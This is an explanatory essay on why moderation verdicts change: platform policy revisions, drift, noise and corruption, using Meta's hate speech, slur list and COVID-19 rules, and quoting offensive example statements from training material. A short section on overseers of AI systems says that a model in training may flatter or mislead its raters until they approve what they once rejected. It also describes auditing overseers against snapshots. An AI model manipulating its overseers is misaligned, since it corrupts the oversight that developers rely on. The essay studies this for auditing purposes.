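# Content moderation policy revisions as a case of legitimate change in judges' verdicts

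## How a moderator's verdict is made and why it can change

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform and which must come down. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok publish rules, which human moderators and automated systems apply to individual posts. Each decision on a post, such as "remove" or "allow", is a verdict. The rules and guidance in force on a given date make up a policy version, and a deliberate change from one version to the next is a policy revision. Platforms revise their policies often, and after a revision a moderator may have to allow a post that they had to remove a month earlier. Companies that build AI systems also depend on human or automated judges, and they need to know whether a change in verdicts comes from a new standard or from a fault in the judge.

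A comment about Kenyan politics went through such a change in 2025. A Facebook user mocked a post about Kenya's former deputy president, Rigathi Gachagua, and wrote that a political statement was meant for "tugeges", referring to Gachagua's supporters. Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the word to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024 after concluding that people used it to insult the intelligence of the Kikuyu, Gachagua's ethnic group. An automated tool removed the comment, and a human moderator upheld the removal on appeal. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's content decisions. The Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* recounts that its questions prompted Meta to review the word again. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025 and restored the comment on July 23, five months after it was posted.

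Meta had changed one entry in a word list, while the comment and the public rule against slurs stayed the same. Both verdicts followed the policy in force at the time, and the Board accepted that the removal was in line with Meta's internal guidance. The Board still overturned the removal on December 9, 2025 (Meta, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, 2025). It thought the word had taken on a broader political meaning and should not have counted as a slur when the user wrote it, and arguably not in January 2024 either. A moderator can therefore apply a policy correctly even when the policy itself contains a mistake.

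### What a moderator works from

Users see only part of what moderators use. *Policy Development*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes public community standards as accessible but imprecise, and usually without examples. Moderators also use internal enforcement guidelines, which contain detailed instructions and flow charts called decision trees. If the public rule bans nudity, the guidelines might specify which body parts a picture may show, how much of them, and in which contexts. Companies have mostly kept these guidelines private, partly because people could use them to get around the rules and partly because they change too often to keep a public copy up to date.

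Enforcement details can make up most of a moderation policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words of policy at the social network Bluesky and 26,000 at Meta, where 21,000 of the words were details of enforcement. They also had AI models judge the same Bluesky posts with different amounts of policy detail. Bluesky does not disclose its human moderators' rules, so the researchers had to use those of Hive, an outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels. With only short definitions of each type of harm, the models flagged far more of a random sample than human annotators did, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging. Even so, 95 to 96 percent of verdicts stayed the same at every level of detail, which makes sense if most posts are harmless on any reading.

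Some internal instructions tell moderators what to do when in doubt. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the public rule on attacks against groups, makes an exception for content about less than half of a group, but leaves open how to treat a sentence about "immigrants" that contains neither "some" nor "most". Under Meta's unpublished guidance, moderators leave content up if it is unclear whether it refers to more than half of the group. Meta therefore allowed a German post that described immigrants as gang rapists. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of the Oversight Board ordered the post's removal and recommended the opposite default. Meta removed the post but kept the default, arguing in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) that a reversal would restrict legitimate speech.

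Moderators also learn from worked examples, which show them how to weigh considerations that a written rule can only name. *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, describes training material for a looser policy that YouTube introduced in December 2024. One example was a South Korean broadcast of more than three hours in which a commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine. YouTube had left the video up because most of it discussed the president's impeachment and arrest, and because the company thought the wish "not feasible", a reason that moderators could not have worked out from a general rule about harm.

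Moderators also rely on lists of slurs specific to each market. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, regional teams propose a word after studying how people in the market use it and collecting at least 50 pieces of content that contain it, and policy teams then review the evidence. Staff audit the lists every year. Moderators do not always remove content that contains a listed word, since people may use it to report on a slur, condemn it or describe themselves. But they lean towards removal if the context is missing and no permitted use is apparent. The review software highlights listed words on the moderator's screen, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*. A change to a list can therefore alter verdicts across a whole market without a change to the main policy, as it did in Kenya.

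Meta's reviewers can escalate hard cases to subject matter experts. *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, where a verdict may depend on the relationship between two people. Meta also has rules that need "additional information and/or context to enforce". In its opinion on cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for selected accounts, the Oversight Board found that ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could apply the full range of rules. A front-line moderator may therefore have fewer rules to apply than a specialist, and the two can disagree about a post without either having made a mistake.

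### How quality checks score a verdict

Moderators are not supposed to judge posts by their own values. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) says the aim is to keep reviewers' personal perspectives "out of the equation entirely", so that in theory any two reviewers would decide the same post the same way. The company audited a sample of decisions each week and also audited the auditors' work.

Such audits measure agreement with policy. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the share of posts the company acted on that violated its rules. Staff relabel a sample of those posts. Two people may do this independently, with a third to break ties. A precision of 98 to 99 percent means that, by the second reviewers' reading of the policy, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 posts the company acted on were violations. By this measure, the removal of the Kenyan comment was correct when it happened but would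 have been an error in August. A moderator who privately thought the comment harmless and allowed it in March would have been marked as making an error.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, put the same idea into mathematics. They work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform also known as RedNote, and their definition of accuracy attaches a date to the right answer:

A judge's accuracy at time t is the expected share of posts on which the judge's verdict matches the correct label under the policy in force at that time.

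The test set contains 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts, though the posts themselves stayed the same. The old and new labels on each post are an example of paired verdicts, which are two verdicts on the same item, one under each policy. A judge who had matched every old label and kept judging the same way would match 80 percent of the new ones.

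Accuracy figures therefore apply to a particular period. The outside auditor's opinion in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), for instance, covers enforcement metrics for October to December 2021 and the criteria specified for them. Comparing scores from before and after a policy revision is risky unless one knows how many of the correct answers changed.

The same problem affects what TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* calls reverse quality sampling. Managers put posts with known answers into the ordinary queue, indistinguishable from new posts, and check how moderators judge them. TSPA warns that older samples may not reflect the situations reviewers now face. After a policy revision, the stored answers may also be out of date. If they are, the check will penalize moderators for applying the new rule until someone relabels the samples.

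### A formula for a verdict

The influences on a verdict fit into one line:

v = f(x, c, p, r) + noise

Here v is the verdict, x the content of the post, c the circumstances and known facts, p the policy version and r the judge (a human or AI reviewer). The function f gives the verdict that this judge would usually reach from these inputs. The plus sign is shorthand, since verdicts such as "remove" aren't numbers. Noise usually makes no difference, but it occasionally reverses the verdict.

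With x held fixed, a verdict can change for several reasons.

| Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy revision | Those in charge of the rules deliberately change p | Meta takes "tugeges" off its slur list |
| Changed circumstances | c changes under the same rule | An election nears, and an attack on a religion becomes likely to lead to violence |
| Drift | A judge's way of applying an unchanged p shifts lastingly, whatever the cause | After months of abusive posts, a moderator starts to allow insults that the rule still forbids |
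| Noise | The same judge varies on the same item under the same policy | A moderator removes a borderline joke on Monday and allows it on Thursday |
| Corruption | An influence that should have no say changes the judgment | A moderator takes a bribe to leave up a fraudulent advertisement |

Some cases involve more than one of these categories. In Kenya the meaning of a word shifted, which is a change in c. But Meta had fixed the word's meaning in a list that is part of p, so the shift didn't affect verdicts until Meta revised the list. Drift and corruption can also occur together, because drift describes a pattern and corruption describes a cause. For example, a moderator who has become permanently lenient because of threats shows both.

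Confusion also arises when reviewers don't learn of a revision. TSPA describes a training update that does not reach one office properly, so a whole group of reviewers makes the same mistake. If the update was meant to announce a new rule, their verdicts are stale, meaning that they still follow the old policy. The mistake is drift if the update was a refresher that taught them to misread an old rule.

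Lu and colleagues point out that AI models are also subject to noise, and may return different verdicts when given the same content and instructions twice. They had three general-purpose models each describe the same posts five times, then used each description to look up similar past cases. Depending on the model and the type of post, the five closest cases changed between runs for 8 to 23 percent of posts. Such a change doesn't necessarily alter the verdict, but it shows how much the retrieved cases can vary while the policy stays the same.

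Corruption can enter through r or through p, and it is much harder to detect when it enters through p. A bribed moderator departs from the policy, so an audit may catch the bad verdicts. But if an advertiser secretly gets a platform's managers to class criticism of its product as harassment, every moderator can apply the policy faithfully and the auditors will find nothing wrong, because they check verdicts against the corrupted policy.

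Platforms often face pressure over their rules. TSPA describes business partners who influence policy by threatening to reduce or end their dealings with a platform, and authorities that back their demands with penalties. It treats both as ordinary considerations in policy work, and some of this influence may be proper. A revision can therefore be deliberate without being legitimate. It is legitimate only if the people who made it were entitled to do so and did it in a proper way.

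### Changed verdicts and changed effort

A post can also stay up because nobody judged it. When Meta revised its hate speech rules in January 2025, it kept the rule against slurs but announced that it would search less for violations it considered less severe and rely more on user reports. In Kenya, Meta kept its automated search running because of the elections due in 2027, and that search caught the "tugeges" comment. In a country without such a search, a comment with a listed slur might have stayed up until somebody reported it. A moderator who saw it would still have removed it, so the change was in enforcement and not in v.

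Removal counts cannot show on their own whether moderators' judgment has changed, because they also depend on what people upload and how thoroughly the platform searches for violations. In the first three months of 2025 YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to the article in The Star, even though it had told its moderators the previous December to leave up more videos on matters of public interest. Posts that stay up are also ambiguous. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample from Bluesky, human annotators found that 2.7 percent of posts broke the rules, while the platform had labeled 0.6 percent. Outsiders cannot tell which of the missed posts Bluesky's system had judged acceptable and which it had never examined. Showing that judgment has changed requires verdicts on the same items from before and after the policy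 revision.

### Overseers of AI systems

AI developers rely on people to rate a system's answers, and on AI models to grade those answers or watch for forbidden actions. The verdicts of these overseers help determine which behavior the developer rewards in training and which actions it blocks. In the formula, r is the overseer and p is its instructions.

With an AI judge, p and r can be easier to separate than with a person. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) explains that large language models can take in a written policy and examples when they judge, whereas earlier systems had to learn the standard in training. An auditor can therefore give such a model a new policy text without changing the model, while retraining an older classifier on a new policy changes p and r together.

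Overseers can go wrong in ways that their own verdicts do not reveal. For example, a system in training may start to produce answers that flatter or mislead the person rating them, and that person may gradually approve of things they would once have rejected. Auditors therefore compare an overseer's present verdicts with a snapshot, which is either a saved earlier state of the overseer or a record of its earlier verdicts. Only a record is possible for a human overseer, but an AI model can be saved and run again, even on items that did not exist when the auditor saved it.

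If the present overseer and the snapshot disagree by more than noise would explain, something has changed, but we can't tell what from the disagreement alone. A manipulated overseer will disagree with its snapshot, but so will an honest one whose instructions the developer has properly revised, just as any moderator who allowed the Kenyan comment in August 2025 would have disagreed with the record of its removal.

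## Hate speech: changing the rule itself

A change of rule is a policy revision in which those in charge rewrite a rule while the content of a post and the known facts about it stay the same. In the formula, p changes while x and c do not. For example, Meta's hate speech policy required moderators to remove the sentence "Immigrants are all thieves" in December 2024 and to allow it from January 7, 2025, though nobody had learned anything new about immigrants or the sentence in the meantime. A single post could receive both verdicts because, as the Oversight Board has noted, Meta applies an updated policy to everything on its platforms, including older posts.

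Companies often cite facts about the world to justify rewriting a rule. The revision still changes the rule if a moderator could not have used those facts to reach the new verdict under the old text.

Some policy edits don't change any verdicts. According to the public change log for its hate speech policy, Meta renamed "code words" (words that stand in for a protected group) "frequently used proxies". In another entry, Meta added an exception for people who curse at a gender after a romantic break-up, and explained that the edits "do not reflect policy changes" and only describe existing enforcement better. If so, moderators were already making the exception before it appeared in the public text.

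### Holocaust denial, 2018 to 2022

In July 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told Recode that Facebook should not take down posts that deny the Holocaust. His reasons, according to Fortune (2018), were that "there are things that different people get wrong" and that it is hard to know what a person intends. Facebook would instead rank such posts lower in the News Feed to keep them from going viral, according to The Jerusalem Post. After an outcry, Zuckerberg added that he found denial deeply offensive but thought that "the best way to fight offensive bad speech is with good speech", according to PBS. Moderators were therefore supposed to leave up a plain denial that didn't call for harm or violence.

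On October 12, 2020, the company banned all content that denies or distorts the Holocaust. Bickert (2020), its head of content policy, gave two reasons in *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*: antisemitism was rising around the world, and many people, especially the young, knew alarmingly little about the Holocaust. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 39, almost a quarter said they thought the Holocaust was a myth or exaggerated, or weren't sure. Jewish Insider (2020) reported that Bickert later said the combination of the two had prompted the decision. Zuckerberg wrote that his thinking had "evolved" as he saw data on antisemitic violence. He had also faced a public campaign. According to PBS, Holocaust survivors had posted 75 videos, one a day, urging him to remove such posts, and the organizers believed the survivors' moral authority had made a difference.

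The company had changed its view of how much harm Holocaust denial posts did and whether to remove them. It was not responding to new facts about the Holocaust, and the posts were as false in September as in November.

Even so, Meta and the Oversight Board disagree about how much the new text changed. According to Meta's account in the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024), moderators applying the earlier rule would have removed Holocaust denial only if the post also contained other hate speech or broke another rule. If so, the revision reversed the correct verdict on most posts denying the Holocaust. The Board thought that the policy's existing ban on "mocking the concept, events or victims of hate crimes" already covered most Holocaust denial, which would mean that moderators had been leaving up posts the rule forbade.

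Meta's internal guidance might have settled the matter, but outsiders can't tell whether it named the Holocaust as an example of a hate crime in September 2020. Meta told the Board that the guidance includes this example now, but that the company doesn't log changes to the guidance as it does changes to the public rules. Zuckerberg's remarks in 2018 make it more likely that Meta's account correctly describes what moderators were told to do, whatever the best reading of the public text is.

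On November 23, 2022, Meta reworded its ban on Holocaust denial. The 2020 text had listed "denying or distorting information about the Holocaust" among dehumanizing comparisons. The new version dropped the reference to distortion and gave "Holocaust denial" as an example of harmful stereotypes historically used in intimidation, exclusion or violence. In the change log, Meta said it was merging duplicate passages and that the update "does not reflect a change in enforcement".

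The Oversight Board found the new wording less clear. A United Nations resolution had urged social media companies to act against "Holocaust denial or distortion". Holocaust denial does not always involve a direct stereotype of Jews. A moderator with only the new text might allow a post that accepts that the genocide happened but understates the number of victims. Meta doesn't seem to have wanted that result, since it later told the Board that a cartoon meme disputing the figure of six million counted as denial.

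### Tiers and the "more than half" rule

Meta's policy covers attacks on people because of what it calls protected characteristics, such as race, national origin, religion, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. Meta sorts these attacks into two tiers of severity. Tier 1 includes comparisons with animals, claims that members of a group are murderers or sexual predators, hopes that they die or fall ill, certain historical stereotypes, and slurs. Tier 2 includes insults, calls for exclusion, some expressions of disgust, and targeted cursing. The policy used to have a third tier for exclusion and slurs, but Meta moved exclusion up to Tier 2 and slurs to Tier 1.

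Moderators must remove both Tier 1 and Tier 2 attacks on a religion or a race, so the tier makes little difference to the verdict. It matters a great deal for immigrants, because Meta treats immigration status as a "quasi-protected" characteristic and protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from Tier 1 attacks only. If Meta moves a type of attack from Tier 1 to Tier 2, moderators must still remove it when it targets Muslims or Mexicans, but must allow it when it targets immigrants.

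Tier 1 has exceptions for content about less than half of a group and for content about people described as having committed violent or sexual crimes. A moderator should therefore remove "most immigrants are murderers" and allow "some immigrants are murderers". Posts that leave the proportion unclear stay up, as the German post about gang rape did at first. An earlier version of the policy protected all subsets of a group except those violent or sexual offenders. When Meta added the exception for less than half of a group to the public text, it called the change a clarification.

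A moderator can work through the sentence "Most refugees are thieves" as follows:

1. The target is refugees, whose status is quasi-protected, so only Tier 1 applies.
2. "Most" means more than half, so the exception for small subsets does not apply.
3. Before January 7, 2025, calling a group thieves was a Tier 1 attack, and the verdict was "remove".
4. Since that date it has been a Tier 2 attack, and the verdict is "allow".

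### What Meta rewrote in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened much of it. Joel Kaplan, its new head of global policy, argued that users should be able to post what people could say "on TV or the floor of Congress". Zuckerberg cited recent elections and called the old restrictions on topics like immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (Ortutay, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, 2025). He also argued that complex systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even one percent of posts would affect millions of people (Axios, *Meta's new policies open gate to hate*, 2025). The Oversight Board later objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

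Kaplan's argument and Zuckerberg's practical argument support different remedies. If moderators wrongly remove permitted posts, a company can train them better or require more certainty before removal, without changing the rule. A simpler rule may also reduce mistakes, but parts of the new policy require moderators to make finer distinctions than before.

For example, the old Tier 2 banned generalizations that a protected group was "mentally ill", "crazy" or "insane", and separately banned calling a group "freaks" or "abnormal". The new text still counts allegations of mental illness as insults, but Meta now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta justifies the exception by citing political and religious debate about these subjects and the casual use of words like "weird". A moderator must still remove a post that calls the members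 of a religion mentally ill.

The exception also applies only to certain insults. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* lists hypothetical posts from Meta's training material for the revision. Meta marked "Trans people are mentally ill" as "Allow" but "Lesbians are so stupid" as "Remove", because insults about stupidity were still banned.

The old Tier 1 also banned comparing women to household objects or property, Black people to farm equipment, and people to feces, filth or diseases such as cancer, as well as calling transgender or non-binary people "it". In January Meta limited the ban on dehumanizing comparisons to "animals, pathogens, or other sub-human life forms". It removed the reference to women as household objects from the policy. The comparison of Black people to farm equipment stayed in Tier 1, but under harmful stereotypes, and dirtiness became a Tier 2 insult. Under the new rules,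 according to the leaked examples, "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" must come down, but a cruder sentence about filthy immigrants may stay up.

Because Meta moved some phrases elsewhere, a list of deleted lines overstates what it permitted. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists what the company took out, using dated records from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online services' terms. It describes the farm equipment comparison and accusations that a group are criminals as newly allowed, although Meta's text still bans the comparison and many such accusations. Schneider also writes that Meta removed every mention of offline violence. Meta did delete a general statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence, but the current policy still says that harmful stereotypes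 are often linked with such violence.

The tiers matter most for accusations of crime. The old Tier 1 covered violent criminals, sexual predators and "other criminals", with thieves and bank robbers as examples. Meta kept the first two in Tier 1 and moved lesser offenses to Tier 2 as allegations of "basic criminality". The Oversight Board explained that, as a result, Meta now allows the assertion that most migrants are thieves. Meta still prohibits the assertion that most of them are rapists or violent criminals.

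Meta made many smaller changes too. It dropped the bans on saying that a group does not exist and on expressions such as "I hate" and "I don't like". It allowed arguments for keeping women or men out of military, police and teaching jobs, and the same arguments about gay people if they rest on religious belief. According to The Intercept, it also removed a word for transgender people from its list of slurs. The public text became stricter in one place, where the ban on political exclusion now also covers arguments for imprisoning a protected group.

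The table compares verdicts on six statements from the training material before and after the revision. Meta marked the later verdicts, and the earlier ones follow from the old wording in the change log.

| Statement | Before January 7, 2025 | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are all thieves" | Remove | Allow | Lesser crimes moved to Tier 2, which does not protect immigrants |
| "Immigrants are grubby, filthy pieces of shit" | Remove | Allow | Comparisons with filth and feces left Tier 1 |
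| "Trans people are mentally ill" | Remove | Allow | New exception for gender and sexual orientation |
| "I don't care for white people" | Remove | Allow | Meta dropped the ban on expressions of dismissal |
| "Black people are all drug dealers" | Remove | Remove | Accusations of lesser crimes remain banned against a race |
| "All Syrian refugees are rodents" | Remove | Remove | Comparisons with animals remain in Tier 1 |

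Each row is a set of paired verdicts that the policy called for, not decisions that moderators made on real posts. The material is also not fully reliable, since Meta told The Intercept after publication that it had marked one example wrongly.

Other examples are hard to reconcile with the public text. The training material marked "Japanese are all Yakuza" as "Allow". This may be because the old Tier 1 listed members of criminal organizations among violent criminals and the new one doesn't mention them. But Tier 2 bans allegations of basic criminality against a nationality, and it is unclear why calling all Japanese people gangsters should be more acceptable than calling all Black people drug dealers. A moderator with only the public rule would probably remove both. If a moderator who had seen the training material allowed the remark about Japanese people, an outsider might mistake a faithful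 verdict for an error.

The material also distinguishes "Migrants are no better than vomit", which may stay up, from "Muslims make me want to throw up", which must come down. The verdicts differ because of two distinctions from the old policy. The targets have different levels of protection, and only the second sentence says that a group makes the speaker sick, which Tier 2 still forbids. Someone who remembered the revision only as a loosening of the rules on disgust could easily misjudge the second sentence.

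### What stayed the same

According to Axios, Meta stressed that many protections remained, including its ban on specific threats. It kept its list of protected characteristics and its general rule against slurs, though it took a word off the list moderators use to apply that rule. It also kept the Tier 1 bans on Holocaust denial, blackface and claims that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions. It did not change the threshold of half a group or the exceptions for people who quote hateful speech to report or condemn it.

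Two posts about immigration show that a revision can leave a verdict unchanged even when both concern the same subject. One was the German post about gang rape. In the other, a Polish political alliance attacked the European Union's migration pact with a meme that used "murzyn", a word for Black people that many Poles consider derogatory. Meta had considered adding the word to its slur list in 2023 but decided against it, partly because it judged the word's use historically neutral. Meta allowed both posts before the revision and told the Oversight Board that the January changes did not affect either decision.

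The Board's majority wanted both the Polish and the German posts removed, and it too reached the same result under the old and new rules. The majority considered "murzyn" a slur and read the German post as a statement about immigrants in general. A minority disagreed on both points. These differences came from how people read the posts and the parts of the policy that Meta hadn't changed, so the revision can't explain them.

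An auditor could therefore use the January revision to work out which verdicts should change. If moderators followed the new policy and nothing else changed, more posts calling immigrants thieves should have stayed up after January 7, while verdicts on posts comparing refugees with rodents should have stayed the same. If moderators had started to allow the rodent comparisons too, the new text would not have justified it, and the auditor would have had to look for another cause, such as drift or a misunderstanding of the training.

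### A stricter rule on "Zionist"

Meta had also made rules stricter after the Holocaust denial ban. On July 9, 2024, it widened the circumstances in which moderators treat "Zionist" as a proxy for Jewish or Israeli people. A proxy is a word that doesn't name a protected characteristic but that people commonly use to refer to one. When moderators treat a word as a proxy, they apply the same bans as if the post had named the protected group. The revision thus changed whom certain posts counted as attacking, but not which attacks were forbidden.

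Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) describes how moderators had previously treated the word as a proxy for Jews or Israelis in two narrow cases: when a post compared Zionists with rats, and when the context made that meaning clear. Meta's example of such context was a post that mentioned Jews celebrating Passover and went on, "I hate those Zionists." In other cases, moderators treated Zionists as supporters of a political movement, whom users may insult as they may supporters of any other.

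The new rule also required moderators to remove attacks on "Zionists" that used certain antisemitic stereotypes or threatened harm, unless the attacks were explicitly about the political movement. The banned attacks included claims that Zionists run the world or control the media, comparisons with pigs, filth or vermin, calls for physical harm, denials of existence, and mockery for having a disease. A post that said only "Zionists control the media" might have stayed up in June 2024 if nothing around it showed whom the user meant, but from July 9 moderators had to remove it.

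Meta said it had consulted 145 experts and civil society representatives, reviewed academic literature and studied how people used the word on its platforms. It concluded that its existing guidance did not adequately address that use. The research concerned what people meant by the word, which is part of c in the formula, but Meta did not claim that the meaning had recently shifted. It rewrote the guidance so that moderators would draw a conclusion that had previously required further context.

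That conclusion was contested. Meta acknowledged "nothing approaching a global consensus" on what people mean by "Zionist". Many of those it consulted took the word to refer to Jewish people or Israelis, especially alongside old antisemitic claims, while many others took it to refer to an ideology, or to the Israeli government and its supporters. In the joint statement *Digital Rights Advocates Share Concern over Meta’s Updated Hate Speech Policy* (2024), 7amleh, Jewish Voice for Peace and other groups warned that the revision would further conflate the ideology with Jewish and Israeli identities. Meta tried to limit the rule by naming particular kinds of attack. It left open how to treat "Zionists are war criminals", since people often use a nation's name as shorthand for its government or army, and referred cases on that question to the Oversight Board.

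As of November 25, 2026, Meta's public policy still had the January 2025 wording, including the exception for allegations of mental illness and the lower protection for immigrants. It does not mention "Zionist" and refers only to certain words that Meta treats as frequently used proxies. When Meta treats a word as a proxy for a group, it applies the bans that protect that group, so the January revision probably also weakened the July 2024 rule. Meta dropped its general ban on denials of existence, one of the attacks on "Zionists" that it had promised to remove. According to the training material that The Intercept obtained, statements such as "I hate" no longer violate the policy, so the Passover post that Meta used as its example in 2024 would apparently stay up now.

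## Misinformation: changing the findings a rule relies on

Moderators can't apply a rule against false claims until somebody has decided which claims are false. A ban on false claims about an election depends on who won, and a ban on dangerous medical advice depends on what doctors know about the disease. These conclusions are findings, whether the platform reaches them or takes them from an outside authority. If a finding changes, the correct verdict on a post can change with it, even though the company still forbids the same kind of content.

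Platforms can't ask each moderator to work out whether a vaccine is safe, so they write many findings down. For misinformation, p often consists of a general rule and a list of findings made under it. A company can revise the list without changing the wording of the general rule, as with the Swahili slur list.

### Meta's three conditions for COVID-19 claims

Before the pandemic, Meta removed false health claims only in particular places. In its request for advice from the Oversight Board, Meta (2022) described two occasions in 2019: misinformation about the polio vaccine in Pakistan, after a string of deadly attacks on vaccination workers, and nine vaccine hoaxes in Samoa during a measles outbreak. On January 28, 2020, the company adopted a policy under which it could remove whole categories of claims worldwide. It would remove a claim if three conditions held:

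1. There is a public health emergency.
2. Global or local health authorities say that the claim is false.
3. Those authorities say that the claim can directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

Under the rule, Meta removes a post when the conditions of emergency, falsity and harm are all met. If any one is not met, the post stays up. Outside fact-checkers may still rate it false, in which case Meta labels it and shows it to fewer people.

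For the first condition, Meta relied on the World Health Organization (WHO), which declared an international emergency on January 30, two days after Meta adopted the policy. The WHO had advised Meta that the risk of irreversible harm is high when infection and death rates are unusually high. Meta added that emergencies often begin with a shortage of reliable information, which leaves little to counter a false claim.

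For the other two, Meta relied on bodies such as the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and said it made no judgments of truth itself. But Meta chose which claims to send them, picking them out by monitoring its platforms, according to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023). In one exchange, Meta asked whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The health authority answered that there was no evidence that the vaccines cause heart attacks, that unfounded fear of them could lead to refusal, and that doctors had reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Meta then had to turn such answers into list entries, and a loosely worded entry could have covered accurate posts about myocarditis.

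By 2022 the list held about 80 claims, which Meta published in its Help Center. They fell into five groups:

- the existence and severity of the disease, such as the claim that nobody had died from it
- transmission and immunity, such as the claim that 5G technology spreads the virus
- guaranteed cures or means of prevention, such as creams
- claims that discourage good health practices, such as the claim that face masks contain harmful worms
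- access to health services, such as the claim that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs

Moderators also had to recognize exceptions for jokes, political opinions, some personal stories and questions. They could leave up the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" but not the statement "Vaccines cause autism."

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them after appeals. That is just under 5 percent, but it isn't an error rate, because many users never appeal and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. The totals also combine all the claims, so they don't show how often moderators removed any particular claim.

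People could disagree about harm even when nobody disputed that a claim was false. In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal of a French post that called a combination of an anti-malarial drug and an antibiotic a cure. Experts had told the Board that people in France could not get the drugs without a prescription, and the Board doubted that readers would drop precautions for a cure they couldn't obtain. Meta restored the post but kept the rule, saying that, according to the WHO and others, people who believe in a cure are less likely to keep their distance or wear masks.

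### The claim that the virus was man-made

Early in the pandemic, Meta did not remove posts for claiming that the virus was man-made. *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (Clegg, 2020) listed conspiracy theories about the virus's origin among claims that "don't directly result in physical harm", which Meta left to fact-checkers. The claim therefore did not meet the third condition, whether or not it was false.

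On February 8, 2021, Meta started to remove the claim that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured", along with several claims about vaccines. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post to which Meta added dated updates, announced the change. It described all of these claims as "debunked" and cited consultations with the WHO and other health organizations. On May 26, Meta stopped removing the claim about the virus's origin "in light of ongoing investigations" and after consulting unnamed public health experts. Moderators therefore had to remove the statement "COVID-19 was made in a laboratory" in April but allow it in June.

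The general rule does not seem to have changed. Meta still described the same three conditions in 2022, and it kept removing claims that the vaccines were toxic or ineffective.

The evidence had changed a little. Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* recounts that the Wall Street Journal had just reported that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had been ill enough to seek hospital treatment. Their symptoms fitted both COVID-19 and common seasonal illnesses. On the day of Meta's reversal, President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate further and report within 90 days. The illnesses gave some support to the idea that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but hardly any to the idea that it was man-made, since a laboratory can also leak a natural virus. Biden's order indicated that officials considered the question open,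 but it was not evidence about the virus.

Meta may also have changed how confident health authorities must be that a claim is false before it removes the claim. Suppose Meta removes a claim when their confidence is above a threshold t. The verdict becomes "allow" if their confidence falls below t, or if Meta raises t above it. Meta's policy contains no such number, and its announcement mentioned neither new proof nor a new standard. The move from "debunked" to "ongoing investigations" suggests that confidence had fallen. But Meta may also have grown more cautious about banning a theory that the president had told his agencies to examine, at a time when politicians of both parties were pressing platforms over such posts. Outsiders can't tell which changed, because Meta did not identify any health authority that had withdrawn its earlier conclusion.

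Meta's February decision is even weaker on the harm condition, because Meta did not explain why a claim it had considered physically harmless in 2020 had become dangerous. Health experts had advised it to concentrate on false information about cures, treatment, prevention, health services, and the location or severity of outbreaks, and the origin of the virus fits none of these. Asian Americans Advancing Justice later told the Board that people had scapegoated Asian Americans for bringing the virus to the United States. Belief in a manufactured virus might have made that worse, but Meta's announcement didn't make this argument. If the claim never met the harm condition, Meta departed from its own rule in February, and in May it reached the verdict that the rule had already required.

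The Board took the more charitable view that Meta had responded to changing knowledge. It counted at least two such reversals, one on the origin of the virus and one on its death rate. It recommended that Meta define "false" as false on the best evidence available when it last re-evaluated the policy, and Meta agreed. On that definition, a moderator who removed a claim in March 2021 that the virus was man-made gave a correct verdict under that version of the policy. The verdict would still be correct if somebody later proved the claim. The Board also asked for a change log, because users could not tell when Meta had added or dropped a claim. Meta promised only to consider ways to record the claims it no longer removed.

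### The end of the emergency

By the summer of 2022, Meta doubted that it should keep removing COVID-19 claims. It told the Board that reliable information had become easy to find, that vaccines and milder variants had made the disease less deadly, and that some health authorities thought the worst was over. The Board asked whether any of the 80 claims had stopped being false or harmful as a result. Meta had no information that any had, but it had not asked the health authorities again. In April 2023, the Board advised Meta to keep removing the claims while the WHO's declared emergency lasted, and to reassess each one in the meantime.

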